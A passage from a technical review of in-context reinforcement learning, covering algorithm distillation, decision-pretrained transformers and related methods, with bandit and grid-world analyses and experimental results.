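Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, worked out what supervised pretraining converges to when one policy collects the histories and another supplies the labels. The labelling policy may know the task, or may see the whole record, including what happens later. The model sees only the history so far, so it learns the average of the labelling policy over everything hidden from it:

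π̄(a | h) = E[ π_label(a | task, full record) | h ]

In algorithm distillation, the same learner collects the data and supplies the labels, so the average policy the predictor learns is that learner's own. If the labels are optimal actions, the average policy is Thompson sampling, even if random play produced the histories. The set-up assumes that the data-collecting policy sees only the history, which excludes an expert who knows the better arm. The theory therefore does not rule out self-delusion when such an expert produced the records.

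Lin and colleagues then bounded how far the trained model's expected total reward can be from that of π̄. When each reward lies between −1 and 1, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

c T² √R ( √(log(N T / δ) / n) + √ε )

Here T is the number of steps, n is the number of training trajectories, and c is a constant. N measures the variety of policies the network can represent, and ε measures how badly the best of them fits π̄. The distribution ratio R measures the mismatch between π̄ and the data-collecting policy. Each action in a history has a ratio, which is the probability π̄ gives that action divided by the probability the data-collecting policy gives it. R is the product of these ratios over a history, averaged over the histories π̄ would produce.

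The mismatch matters because the model's own actions produce histories that may have been rare in its training data. In algorithm distillation R is 1, so the mismatch adds nothing, but in other cases R can be large. Suppose the histories come from random pulls of the two-armed bandit, while the labels follow a rule that stays after a win and switches after a loss. Each pull after the first multiplies R by two, so for 20 pulls R is 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. Keeping the part of the bound that depends on n the same size as when R is 1 would then require about 524,000 times as many trajectories.

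This is a worst case, and real models can do better. Lin and colleagues trained models on five-armed bandits with optimal-action labels, varying the share of the history data that came from Thompson sampling rather than random pulls. A larger mismatch made the models perform worse, as the theory suggests. Still, a model trained on purely random histories did about as well as Thompson sampling for roughly the first 30 of 200 pulls.

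When the same learner supplies both the data and the labels, the results closely fit the idea that the predictor copies that learner. Lin and colleagues trained a transformer on 100,000 trajectories from LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that gives extra credit to options it knows little about. The transformer did about as well as LinUCB on bandits with ten arms, and their regret curves coincided on simpler bandits with five arms. The theory also implies that a transformer trained to copy a poor learner will perform poorly, regardless of the number of trajectories.

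### How well the premises hold

Real networks only approximate the weighted average. It is the unique optimum in expectation, but *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that the network must also be able to represent it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which transformers and recurrent networks reached this optimum. However, besides reordering past pulls, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions change when it continues a record with pulls and rewards that it generates itself. These contain no new information, so an ideal predictor's action probabilities should not change on average. Transformers trained to predict the next recorded action and reward failed this second test in all but two of the settings tried.

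Those tests used 5,000 samples each, enough to detect fairly small deviations. In one type of bandit, the same models had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling. The formula therefore seems to predict how much reward a predictor will earn more reliably than it predicts its exact probabilities. A poor fit is also not in itself a reason to expect reward-seeking, because the loss does not favour errors that happen to earn more reward.

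Generalisation is a more serious gap in the argument. The formula applies only to histories that some source could have produced. Perfect experts never pull both arms, so a history with pulls of both has probability zero under every source, and the weights become zero divided by zero. The model will still output probabilities, but the training loss doesn't determine them. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) shows that the model with the lowest possible loss on a finite data set gives the recorded sequences exactly their frequencies in the data. Such a model would give any new sequence probability zero. What a real model does with a new sequence depends on how the network generalises.

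Generalisation can take a model beyond its sources. Transformers trained on enough different regression problems could solve new ones, which made them better predictors and so lowered their loss. There is less reason to expect generalisation to turn random play into play that gets more reward. In early experiments by Lin and colleagues, models generalised poorly when the rewards followed a different distribution or the game ran longer than in training. Those models had learned a skill from good teachers and lost it outside the training conditions, whereas a model trained on random play has no such skill.

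The user can also take the model's most probable action instead of sampling one. The error-prone expert with five arms earns 0.55 per pull. Once the model has identified the best arm, always taking the most probable action earns 0.75, because this filters out the expert's mistakes. This doesn't help with a model of random pulls, which gives every arm the same probability. Improving on random pulls requires another method, such as asking the model for actions that precede a good outcome or adding a planner.

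Selection for reward can also come from the training target. A model that predicts random pulls of the two-armed bandit falls short of the best arm by 0.3 on every pull, so its regret grows linearly. The value-estimating transformer in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* avoids this. Its training target is the reward received plus the highest value the model currently assigns to any next action, and in use it takes the action with the highest estimated value. In Dark Room, a model trained this way on random data earned an average of 14.5, compared with 0.4 for a version that could not use its context. Both the target and the choice of action favour actions that earn more reward, so random data can be enough for improvement when the selection for reward happens outside the data.

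## Training on records of learning: algorithm distillation

If a predictor repeats the behaviour in its data, training it on records of a learner should produce a model that learns. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks, saved everything the algorithms did from the first poor episodes to the last good ones, and trained a transformer to predict the recorded actions. "Distillation" usually means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another.

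### The method

A learning agent's actions depend on earlier episodes because those episodes changed its weights. We can therefore ignore the weights and treat the agent as a mapping from long histories to actions. Laskin and colleagues try to copy this mapping in three steps.

1. Draw a task at random and train a fresh agent on it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm until it plays well. Save every observation, action and reward in order. Repeat this for many tasks.
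2. Cut random stretches from these histories, each long enough to cover more than one episode. Train a transformer to give each recorded action a high probability, given everything before it in the stretch.
3. Freeze the weights and let the transformer act in a new task, starting from an empty context that fills with its own play. Once the context is full, the oldest items drop out.

The loss is again the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. The second step is essential because the source agent's skill hardly changes within one episode, so a short stretch shows its policy but little of its learning. Over several episodes the agent improves, and a model must account for that improvement to predict the later actions well. Earlier transformers trained on reinforcement learning records had contexts much shorter than an episode, which is probably why nobody had seen them improve by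 trial and error.

### The test environments

Laskin and colleagues chose environments in which the player cannot see where the reward is and must find it by trial and error. Their Dark Room has 81 squares and episodes of 20 steps. The player starts in the centre and observes only its own coordinates. A harder version has 289 squares and gives a single reward per episode.

In Dark Key-to-Door, the player gets a reward of 1 for finding an invisible key and, once it has the key, another 1 for finding an invisible door. The key and the door can each be on any of the 81 squares, which makes 6,561 tasks. Episodes last 50 steps and start from a random square.

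Watermaze imitates a classic experiment in which a rat swims around a pool to find a platform under the surface. The player sees a three-dimensional arena as small colour images and can use the patterns on the walls to remember a place. The platform can be anywhere, so the number of tasks is unlimited.

The adversarial bandit has ten arms and lasts 100 pulls. The rewards are mostly under odd-numbered arms in 95% of training cases and mostly under even-numbered arms in 95% of test cases, so a model that has only memorised which arms tend to give rewards will do badly in testing.

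For the bandit, the histories came from UCB, a standard method that prefers arms that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried. For the two grid environments, the group collected 2,000 histories from A3C, which trains a policy on the experience of many copies of the player acting in parallel. For Watermaze, the group collected 4,000 histories from DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action.

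### What the models did

The distilled models improved over successive episodes in every environment, with their weights frozen. Laskin and colleagues used RL², which trains directly for reward, as an upper bound and trained it for a billion steps. The distilled models learned only from recordings, but they matched RL²'s final performance in the grid environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. In Key-to-Door they came close to the best possible score, although fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks had appeared in training.

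The most informative baseline had the same design and the same long contexts but trained only on the play of fully trained experts. In Dark Room, a harder version of Dark Room, and Watermaze, its return stayed flat or fell. Laskin and colleagues explain that a new task first requires exploration, and the model had seen only experts, which don't explore. It also had no examples of what to do after a failure, so training didn't determine how it would respond to one. Self-delusion may have contributed, if the model treated its own walk to a square as evidence that the goal was there. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

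The expert-trained model did improve slightly in Key-to-Door. In that environment, the player sometimes starts an episode near the key and finds it by chance, which puts the model back in a situation like those in its training data.

In another test, the group filled the context with play from a source agent at some stage of its training, from nearly random to nearly expert, and let each model continue. The expert-trained model roughly maintained the level of play in its context. The distilled model improved in every case until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the play in its context was better.

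A further experiment varied the length of the context used in training. Models with contexts of two to four episodes learned almost optimally, and the first signs of improvement appeared at about one episode. (The environment was Dark Room according to the paper's text and Key-to-Door according to the figure.) A context of about one episode still holds most of the previous episode when a new one begins.

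The number of training tasks mattered as much. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks did not improve on new ones. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat but played poorly, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. The transformer seems less important, because an older recurrent network trained on the same histories also learned in context, though less well.

### Why the copy can be faster than the original

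Although the distilled models were trained to imitate their source algorithms, they needed far fewer steps, partly because of how the training histories were saved. The A3C source had 100 players acting at once, all contributing to the same policy, so by the time one player had finished 50 episodes, the algorithm had learned from about 5,000. The researchers saved each player's history separately, so each record shows very fast improvement that relied on experience missing from that record. A model that copies this pace with a single player uses about a hundredth of the steps.

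Laskin and colleagues got a similar effect with one player instead of several in parallel. They trained A3C on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, then kept every tenth episode. In the thinned records, the player goes from novice to expert in 200 episodes, and the model trained on them learned much faster than A3C had. A3C still reached slightly higher final scores.

The weighted average from the previous section helps explain how a model can copy improvement without seeing what causes it. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive this average for algorithm distillation, averaging over possible tasks instead of sources. If the model sees the whole history, the task has no further effect on the source's next move, so the average is the source's own choice.

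This changes when episodes are missing. An agent late in its training heads for the goal because of rewards in episodes that the model cannot see, so its next move does depend on the task. The model then predicts best by inferring from the visible episodes where the goal probably is and how skilled the agent has become, and predicting a move in that direction. This replaces the source agent's slow learning with a quick inference about the task, which is possible because the model's weights already contain what all the tasks have in common, whereas each source agent started without that knowledge.

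In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) kept between one in four and one in ten episodes in the learning records, depending on the environment. They warn that in-context learning becomes unstable if the records are too sparse.

### A simpler explanation

These models may only be doing quick inference about a narrow set of tasks. Some readers of the original experiments objected that the tasks were too similar and too easy to reveal a general learning algorithm. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal, which stays fixed across episodes, so a single reward in the context fully identifies the task. The model could therefore succeed by returning to where it last received a reward, or wandering if it has received none. It might also have learned a few refinements, such as trying another part of the room after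 an episode without reward, or matching the skill level of the recent episodes in its context. None of this requires planning or weighing exploration against exploitation.

The short context adds to the doubt. A model whose context holds only the last few episodes can do well when one success is enough to show what to do. In a large environment where the same action can have different results, it would have to gather statistics over many episodes, and the early ones would drop out of the context before it had enough.

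On this view, the expert-trained model's failure is not evidence that the model trained on learning histories has learned a general algorithm. When every expert episode includes the reward, the data cannot teach a model that episodes with and without a reward call for different behaviour. Such a model could pick a square it knows from training and keep walking there forever. The learning histories contain both kinds of episode, which is enough to teach the simple rule.

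The rule satisfies the definition of in-context reinforcement learning used here, as long as it works for goal squares that were not in the training data. The dispute is over how much the model could learn outside the family of tasks it trained on.

The rule has to be more complex in Key-to-Door, because the model must remember two squares and visit them in order. Each episode starts in a different place, so the model can't just repeat its earlier moves. It also can't rule out a square after one unrewarded visit, since the door gives no reward until the player has the key. But "go to where the first reward came, then to where the second came" still solves every task. With about 2,000 training tasks drawn at random, each square would have held the key about 25 times and the door about 25 times, so only the pairings in the new tasks are unfamiliar. Good results on these pairings rule out memorisation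 of whole tasks, but the simple rule would produce the same results.

The reversed bandit is a better test because it has no rewarded location to return to, and a single reward is weak evidence of which arm is best. A rule that stayed with an arm after a reward and left it after a failure would leave the best arm every time it failed. The distilled model scored nearly as well as UCB on the reversed bandits, which suggests that it uses more than the last result. RL² learned the ordinary bandits but failed on the reversed ones.

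The two models probably differ because only one was trained for reward. Favouring odd arms earned more reward in training, so training for reward encouraged that preference. UCB starts every task without a preference, so its records contain no such habit for the distilled model to copy. The distilled model did have to apply UCB's rule to histories that were rare in its training data, which goes beyond recalling a familiar answer. But the test tasks were still ten-armed bandits of the same length, and about one training task in twenty had its rewards under the even arms.

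A later experiment shows that a simple rule can be enough to generate the training records. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learning agent with a scripted teacher. In a version of Dark Room with hidden obstacles, the teacher tries new moves until it gets its first reward, then takes the shortest safe path it knows back to that square. A transformer trained on the teacher's records earned more and more reward over 50 episodes in rooms whose goal squares had never been goals in training. Laskin and colleagues had reported the same kind of rising curve. The transformer also received a target return and a cost budget at every step, so the records are not the only possible source of the improvement.

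The simple explanation therefore still accounts for Dark Room and, with small additions, for Key-to-Door and Watermaze. It also fits the models' speed, because a model can return to a known square after one success, while a source agent needs many updates. Laskin and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on Dark Room could learn in context to solve Key-to-Door or another task that needs a different rule. If it could, that would be evidence against the explanation.

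### Inside the network

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which computation a model performs, so they have also examined the networks themselves. There is little evidence of this kind for the original distilled models. Laskin and colleagues plotted attention after 38 episodes and found that the model drew on items from several past episodes to choose its next action. This confirms that the model uses earlier episodes but doesn't show what it extracts from them.

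Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, went much further with a small three-layer transformer. They trained it like the decision-pretrained transformer, to predict the optimal action from a context collected by an exploring walker. Because it was not trained on learning histories, the findings may not carry over to distilled models. The tasks are similar to Dark Room, however. One set used a grid of 25 squares with a hidden reward, and the other used tree-shaped mazes, with 127 positions in the test maze. Each position had its own random pattern of ten numbers instead of coordinates. The patterns in test tasks were new, so the model first had to work out from the walker's moves which positions were neighbours.

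In the grid, the model earned nearly the best possible return once its context contained one reward. When the walker had reached the reward by a roundabout route, the model took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, often across squares that were not in its context. Random actions would have found a shortcut in 2% of tests.

Fang and Rajan then checked for the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free method learns the reward it can expect from each state, called the state's value, and moves towards states with higher values. A model-based method learns how the world changes and searches for a path through it. In the tree mazes, they could read a state's value from the network's activity only within two or three steps of the reward, so it could not guide the network from further away. In the grid, they could read the value everywhere, but it matched straight-line distance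 to the goal better than the number of moves needed, so it looked like a by-product of geometry.

Path search also failed to explain the model's behavior. Planning a route requires looking up the places along it, but the model relied mainly on memories of places near its current position and near the goal. It still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to memories of the places in between.

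In the grid, the network seems to use a simpler method. It joins neighbouring moves into a map of the squares, and by the second layer the researchers could decode both the model's position and the angle to the goal. It then moves in that direction. Blocking memories of the start or the goal in the second layer damaged its choices, but blocking them in the first or third did not, which suggests that the second layer computes the angle.

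The model needed another method for the tree mazes, because direction means little there. Going back towards the root is the right move almost everywhere, and only the six positions on the path from the root to the reward require a left or right turn. The model learned to go back by default. While reading its context, it also marked the memories that lay on the path to the reward, apparently working outwards from the reward. To choose a move, it then only had to check whether its current position was marked. When Fang and Rajan restricted the last layer's attention to memories of the current position, the model's choice did not change.

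For the grid, this is much like "return to where reward came", with a map that lets the model find the way from anywhere. The tree result is harder to describe as returning to a single remembered place, since the network has to link many separate moves into a path. But in both cases, training produced a shortcut that suits one type of world, and the analysis gives no evidence of an algorithm that would work in both.

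### Longer memories, robots and cost limits

Much of the work since 2022 has tried to let distilled models use longer contexts. In a transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length. Beaussant and Mounsif instead used Mamba, a network that carries a running summary forward and whose computation grows only in proportion to length. This let them include an entire thinned learning history in the context.

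Their four environments use simulated robots with continuous actions: an arm reaching for a hidden target, an arm pushing an object to an unknown place, a two-dimensional "cheetah" running at an unknown target speed, and a four-legged "ant" running in an unknown target direction. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size in all four. The longest context worked best for the ant and the pushing arm, and the cheetah needed the full history to work properly. The reaching arm learned faster with a shorter context. These results show that a context of two to four episodes, though enough for Dark Room, is not enough for distillation in general.

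Ma and colleagues added a second transformer that compresses old experience. When the context fills up, it turns the older part into a fixed number of summary items and leaves only the most recent steps in full. To test it, they interrupted a bandit game after 50 pulls with random actions that earned nothing, then resumed the game. An ordinary distilled model with a short context lost the first half of the game and had to explore again. The compressing model was trained only on 50-step interruptions, but it performed about as well as UCB after interruptions of 50, 100 and 200 steps. A model with a context longer than any training record handled 50-step interruptions but did much worse on the longer ones.

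Ma and colleagues also saw the limits of copying a source algorithm in Key-to-Door. Their algorithm learned this task poorly, and both the compressing model and the ordinary one did worse than two methods that used optimal actions or desired returns.

Kwon and colleagues added costs for events such as hitting an obstacle or running above a hidden speed limit, and set a cost budget for each episode. An earlier model, trained on the histories of a learning algorithm that respects such limits, had earned negative returns in both running tasks and had almost never reached the goal in a driving task. Results were much better with the scripted teacher, and the model reached the goal in 49% of its final driving episodes. The teacher doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement, because the earlier model was trained on only eight tasks per environment and was given different tests.

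The group also tried to enforce the budget from outside the model. A second output predicts the cost ĉ(a) of each action, and the system changes the model's action probabilities π(a) to

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−λ ĉ(a))

where λ starts at zero. It rises after an episode that goes over budget and falls after one that stays under, so costly actions become less likely when they have caused trouble. Average cost was lower than for the plain model in all five environments, but the final return was also lower in four. In driving, the cost fell from 14.8 to 11.8 per episode and the success rate from 49% to 46%. The weights stay frozen here too, but some of the adaptation now happens in λ, and the rule for changing λ was written by hand.

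### How new the test tasks are

Using longer contexts and harder bodies to control does not by itself make the test tasks less familiar. Two projects have tried to widen the range of tasks. For *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used 50,000 GPU hours to record learning histories in a grid world with changeable rules. For example, putting two objects side by side may turn them into a third, and the player may have to trigger up to nine such rules in sequence to reach its goal. *Vintix* covers four families of robot and industrial control tasks with one model and a context of 8,192 steps. Its training data come from experts acting with gradually decreasing noise instead of from learners.

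| Work | Training tasks | What differs in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues, Key-to-Door | Fewer than 2,000 | Pairing of key and door squares | Close to optimal |
| Beaussant and Mounsif | 15 to 70 per environment | Target position, speed or direction | Improvement in all four environments, weak for the cheetah |
| Ma and colleagues, robot arm | 50 per skill | Positions of object and goal | Generally as good as ordinary distillation or better |
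| Kwon and colleagues, navigation | 128 per environment | Goals and hazards near the edge instead of the centre | Goal reached in 17% of final episodes with one robot and 49% with the other |
| Nikulin and colleagues, simple tasks | 10,000 | Goals and objects | Average return rises from about 0.28 to 0.4 |
| *Vintix*, changed physics | 87 | Gravity or thickness of the surrounding fluid | Close to the expert, but slower to get there |
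| *Vintix*, new tasks | 87 | The task itself | Mostly unsuccessful |

In the first four rows, the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in their numbers. The results get worse as the differences grow. The source agents of Nikulin and colleagues finished their simple tasks with an average return of 0.915, more than twice what the distilled model reached. On the full data set of 28,876 tasks, the model improved faster but to a similar level, and it had trouble with tasks that involve many rules, even when they came from its training data. That last result suggests that the model failed to copy the learner in the first place, and the group suggests that better network designs might help. The records may also be part of the problem, because many of them begin with an agent that had already practiced on other tasks and scored well from the start.

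*Vintix* improved over repeated episodes on the tasks it had trained on and adjusted to changes in gravity that it could not observe directly. Its developers concluded that it was "not yet capable" of handling significantly new tasks. Its successor, *Vintix II* (2026), expanded the training data to 209 tasks in ten domains, set aside 46 others for testing, and reported much better results on unseen tasks. It also replaced algorithm distillation with a decision-pretrained transformer, so the gain can't be attributed to the broader data alone.

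Even within a familiar family of tasks, each task almost always stays the same from the first episode to the last. Run and Ding point out that histories from such tasks may teach a model to keep relying on whatever earned a high return before. A model trained this way on Dark Room might keep walking to the old square after the goal moved, because no agent in its training data ever had to give up a solution that used to work.

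## Which properties of the data produce improvement

In a learning history, return rises from episode to episode, failures appear as well as successes, and the later actions are mostly good. Algorithm distillation uses all of these useful properties, so we can't tell from its success which ones a model needs. Later methods remove the learner and keep only some of the properties. They all still use reward-based selection, which is any step that favours some actions because they earn more reward. But they move it elsewhere, such as to the labels, the loss, the rule that picks the model's actions, or a program that already has the answer.

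### Rising return without a learner

Zisman and colleagues replaced the learner with an oracle that knows the goal, and used a noise schedule to make its actions less and less random, so the return still rises. They also weakened these demonstrations by ending the schedule before the noise reached zero. In Dark Room, the best play in the weakened demonstrations earned 6.36 per episode, about 40% of the optimum, yet the trained model reached 14.08 on new goals. In Key-to-Door, where the maximum return per episode is 2, the demonstrations earned 1.0 and the model earned 1.74. In Watermaze, the demonstrations earned 0.52 and the model earned 0.92.

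The records contain more skill than their return suggests, so the models may not have surpassed their demonstrators as much as they seem to. Dark Room has five actions. If the demonstrator acts randomly with probability ε, it makes the oracle's move with probability 1 − ε + ε/5 and each other move with probability ε/5. The oracle's move is therefore the most probable one at any noise level below 1. As with the error-prone expert in the five-armed bandit, always taking the most probable action would remove the noise, while sampling from the predicted distribution would reproduce it. The gain over the demonstrators therefore probably comes from a sharpening of the action distribution, either in how the model's actions are selected or in how the network continues the decline in noise beyond the end of the records.

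Demonstrations can be too weak for the model to learn the whole task. Zisman and colleagues compared demonstrators at 50%, 30% and 15% of the optimum in Key-to-Door, with the same amount of data, goals and pace of improvement. At 30%, the model still did better than its demonstrator but had trouble finding the door. At 15%, where the demonstrations earned 0.3 per episode, it learned to collect the key but not the rest of the task. The group suspects that the data contained too few examples of reaching the door. If that shortage was the cause, rather than the low return itself, weak demonstrations might be good enough as long as they complete every part of the task fairly often.

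The pace of improvement in the data also matters. The group spread the fall in noise over 200 to 10,000 episodes per goal, and the model gained most at 2,000. At 200 episodes, the model still beat its demonstrator, but by less, perhaps because the records settled into their final behaviour before showing much exploration. The gain also shrank at 4,000 and 10,000 episodes, probably because a context of a few episodes then shows almost no change in skill.

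Starting with random moves may also limit self-delusion, the error of treating one's own actions as evidence of what an expert knew. In the two-armed bandit where the better arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, an expert with noise ε pulls the better arm with probability 1 − ε/2. Seeing a pull of A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by (2 − ε)/ε, and seeing no reward from that pull divides them by four. At ε = 0.9, the pull multiplies the odds by only 1.2, so after an unrewarded pull a model would correctly conclude that B is probably better. Once ε falls below 0.4, the pull outweighs the missing reward. If ε starts high and falls, the model can therefore learn from early failures while its own moves are still weak evidence. The experiments did not test this calculation.

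The reward-based selection comes from the policy to which noise is added. In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, that policy is the oracle. For Watermaze, Zisman and colleagues had to train agents with PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They also mention an earlier proposal to get rising return by sorting finished trajectories by reward, in which case the selection would come from the sorting. The evaluation of that proposal had a flaw, so it remains unclear whether sorting is enough.

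### Random play with optimal labels

The return doesn't have to rise in the records if each record comes with the best action for a given state. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer, which is trained on such data. Each training example pairs a record of play, which may be random, with a state from the same task and the best action there. The model is trained to predict that action from every length of the record, from one step to all of them, so it learns to answer with little information as well as with a lot.

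The two-armed bandit shows what the labels add. After one unrewarded pull of A, B is the better arm with probability 0.8, so 80% of the random records that begin this way have the label B. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so the model gives B a probability of 0.8. After a second unrewarded pull of A, that probability rises to 0.94. If the first pull had been rewarded, the model would give B a probability of 0.2. Without the labels, the model's prediction would stay at 0.5.

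The theory of Lin and colleagues implies that, in a bandit, sampling from these predictions amounts to Thompson sampling. Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many states. The player draws one possible task, acts for a whole episode as if it were the true one, and then updates the probabilities of the possible tasks.

Lee and colleagues proved that a model that fits its training data exactly will act just like posterior sampling. For tasks with several steps, the proof requires the model to also receive a list of the states it has visited and the actions it has taken in the current episode. The model treats those actions as correct, so it keeps one guess about the goal instead of switching guesses at every step. A model that imitates experts gets stuck because of the same inference, but here the inference lasts for only one episode. The models in the experiments did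 not have this input, so they only approximate posterior sampling.

A second result is that the ideal model does not depend on who produces the records, as long as the player chooses actions from the record alone and the possible records are the same. Random play and a learning algorithm can therefore lead to the same model, and the records need not show a learner improving if the labels are optimal. Experts who know the task are an exception, because their choices reveal hidden facts about it. When Lee and colleagues added records from such experts to the bandit data, the model became more like a cautious method that prefers arms with a well-established reward.

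The bandits in the main experiments had five arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, and each arm's share of the pulls in the records was chosen at random. On new bandits, the model's regret was as low as that of Thompson sampling and UCB, although nobody had trained it to explore. It explores because it samples its actions, and early on several arms could plausibly be the right label. It also coped with rewards that were more or less noisy than those in training.

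Lee and colleagues trained a model on 80 goals in a Dark Room with 100 squares and tested it on the other 20. Given records of random play with an average total reward of 1.1, the model earned 61.5 in a 100-step episode. When the record contained a visit to the goal, the model went straight there. Algorithm distillation did worse with random records because it learns to play somewhat better than its context rather than as well as possible.

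The model can even outperform the learning algorithm that generated its training data. In one set of bandits, the arms' rewards depended on shared features, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use this structure. The trained model clearly outperformed it and nearly matched LinUCB, which was given the features in advance. The model apparently learned the structure from the optimal-action labels across many tasks.

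The action labels don't have to be optimal. Lee and colleagues trained PPO agents on the 80 Dark Room tasks, then used the trained agents' actions as labels and took contexts from their training records. The resulting model did about as well as one trained with optimal labels. It also did better than algorithm distillation, which used the same data but learned to predict the agents' next actions during training. Pairing PPO labels with random contexts gave slightly worse results in some settings.

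Here, reward determines the labels. For a bandit, the programmer looks up the arm with the highest true average reward. In Dark Room, the programmer works out the path to a known goal. If the best action isn't known, someone has to train an agent to find it.

### Giving better actions more weight

If there are no labels, training can still favour the better actions in mediocre records. The Decision Importance Transformer, from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, does this by weighting each recorded action by its advantage. The advantage A(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s, minus the return to expect from the recorded policy in that state. The loss for an action is

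−exp(A(s, a) / η) log π(a | s, D)

where D is the record. An action with an advantage of zero has a weight of 1, a better action counts for more, and a worse one for less. The number η controls how strong the preference is. If the task is known, the best solution is the recorded policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(A/η) and the results rescaled to add up to one. A small η moves the model further from the records, and a large η keeps it close to them.

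In the two-armed bandit with random pulls, if only the next reward counts, the better arm has an advantage of 0.3 and the worse one −0.3. With η = 1, their weights are 1.35 and 0.74. After one unrewarded pull of A, a model trained with these weights would give B a probability of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for plain imitation. With η = 0.1, it would give B 0.80, almost the same as with optimal labels. Weighting can therefore substitute for optimal labels, provided that the advantages are accurate and the records include the better action.

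In practice, the advantages are unknown, and each task may have only a few trajectories. Two more transformers therefore learn to estimate the advantages from the recorded rewards, using what different tasks have in common. In Dark Room, the weighted model started below algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer but overtook both within 40 episodes. A version trained without the weights did poorly, so the recorded data alone did not explain the improvement. The weighted model also did better than algorithm distillation in two robot control tasks.

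For Dark Room, the developers mixed optimal moves into random play to make sure the data covered the best actions, while keeping the average reward below 30% of the optimum. For the robot tasks, they used trajectories recorded while a reinforcement learning agent trained. Reward therefore affected both the data and the weights. The developers think it "highly unlikely" that a model could infer near-optimal actions from random trajectories without any information about optimal policies.

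### Labels from trial runs

State-Action Distillation, the method in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024), trains the same kind of model as Lee and colleagues did but gets the labels from random play. In a bandit, it pulls every arm at random many times and uses the one with the highest average reward as the label. In a grid, it picks a random square and tries each possible move from there, following each with a limited number of random steps. The label is the move that led to the goal soonest. If none reached it in time, the method picks another square.

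For a bandit, Chen and Paternain show that the best arm comes out ahead of a given rival with probability at least 1 − δ if every arm gets at least N pulls, where

N ≥ (8B² / Δ²) log((1 + √(1 − δ)) / δ)

Here B is the largest possible size of a reward, and Δ is the gap between the average rewards of the two best arms. If the arms give a reward 80% and 20% of the time, 82 pulls of each are enough for 95% reliability. If the worse arm gave a reward 75% of the time, the formula would give about 11,800 pulls of each.

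Grids require a stronger assumption. A trial run measures how good a move is when random play follows, but the label should be the best move when good play follows. The two agree if there is only one goal, because a random walker also tends to arrive sooner from a nearer square. They can disagree when there are two goals, as in Chen and Paternain's example of a corridor of five squares, where each step that ends at the left end earns a reward of 1 and each that ends at the right end earns 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.97, a player at the right end can stay there for a total of 30.0 or walk left for a total of 30.4. The best move is left, but random play is unlikely to complete the walk, so staying scores higher in the trial runs. With a discount factor of 0.8, the distant reward is worth much less and the two agree again.

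The method is therefore valid for bandits and for navigation with a single rewarded goal, but for only some other tasks. It also needs more than a file of random trajectories, because someone has to return the player to the same square to try each move. Resetting the player this way is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

The method worked well on new goals in Dark Room, where its online return was only 3.4% lower than that of a model with optimal labels. In Miniworld, where the player sees a three-dimensional room as small images, its return was 57% lower. Long trial runs contain more wandering and give less reliable labels, but short ones only provide labels for squares near the goal. Runs of seven steps worked best in a room of 49 squares.

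Chen and Paternain also trained the older methods entirely on random play, which directly tests how much selection matters. In Dark Room, algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer, trained to predict random actions, each earned about 3% of the return of State-Action Distillation. An earlier version of the Decision Importance Transformer, which weights actions by the return that followed them, earned about 71%, and 80% in a larger room. The first two methods did not select actions by reward at all, while weighting by return recovered most of the benefit. Random data is apparently more useful than the Decision Importance Transformer paper suggested, at least for simple navigation.

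### Learning values from random data

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (September 2026) describes a method that needs neither labels nor trial runs. Its model predicts the value of each action instead of the action itself. In the last round of the two-armed bandit game, an arm's value is its expected reward. A model can learn from random pulls, by plain prediction, that after one unrewarded pull of A the expected reward is 0.68 for B and 0.32 for A. Choosing B is then slightly better than Thompson sampling, which has an expected reward of 0.61.

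In longer tasks, the value of an action also depends on what the player does afterwards, so the training target, called a Q-target, includes the highest value of any next action. A simpler target would be the return that followed in the records, but with random data this measures how well a random player went on to do. In Dark Room, replacing the Q-target with this return lowered the model's return from 14.5 to 9.3 with random data and from 18.3 to 13.8 with expert data. Selecting the best next action therefore helps during training, even before the model selects the highest-valued action in use.

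Experiments with ten-armed bandits show how little this method depends on good demonstrators. The researchers trained models on random pulls, on the choices of LinUCB, or on a mixture, and measured how much reward they missed in 200 pulls:

| Share of LinUCB records in training | Reward missed with Q-targets | Reward missed when predicting recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 221 |
| Half | 36 | 140 |
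| All | 38 | 46 |

A model that predicts actions improves steadily as its data get better. A model trained on Q-targets does slightly worse with better data, perhaps because a good player stops trying the weaker arms.

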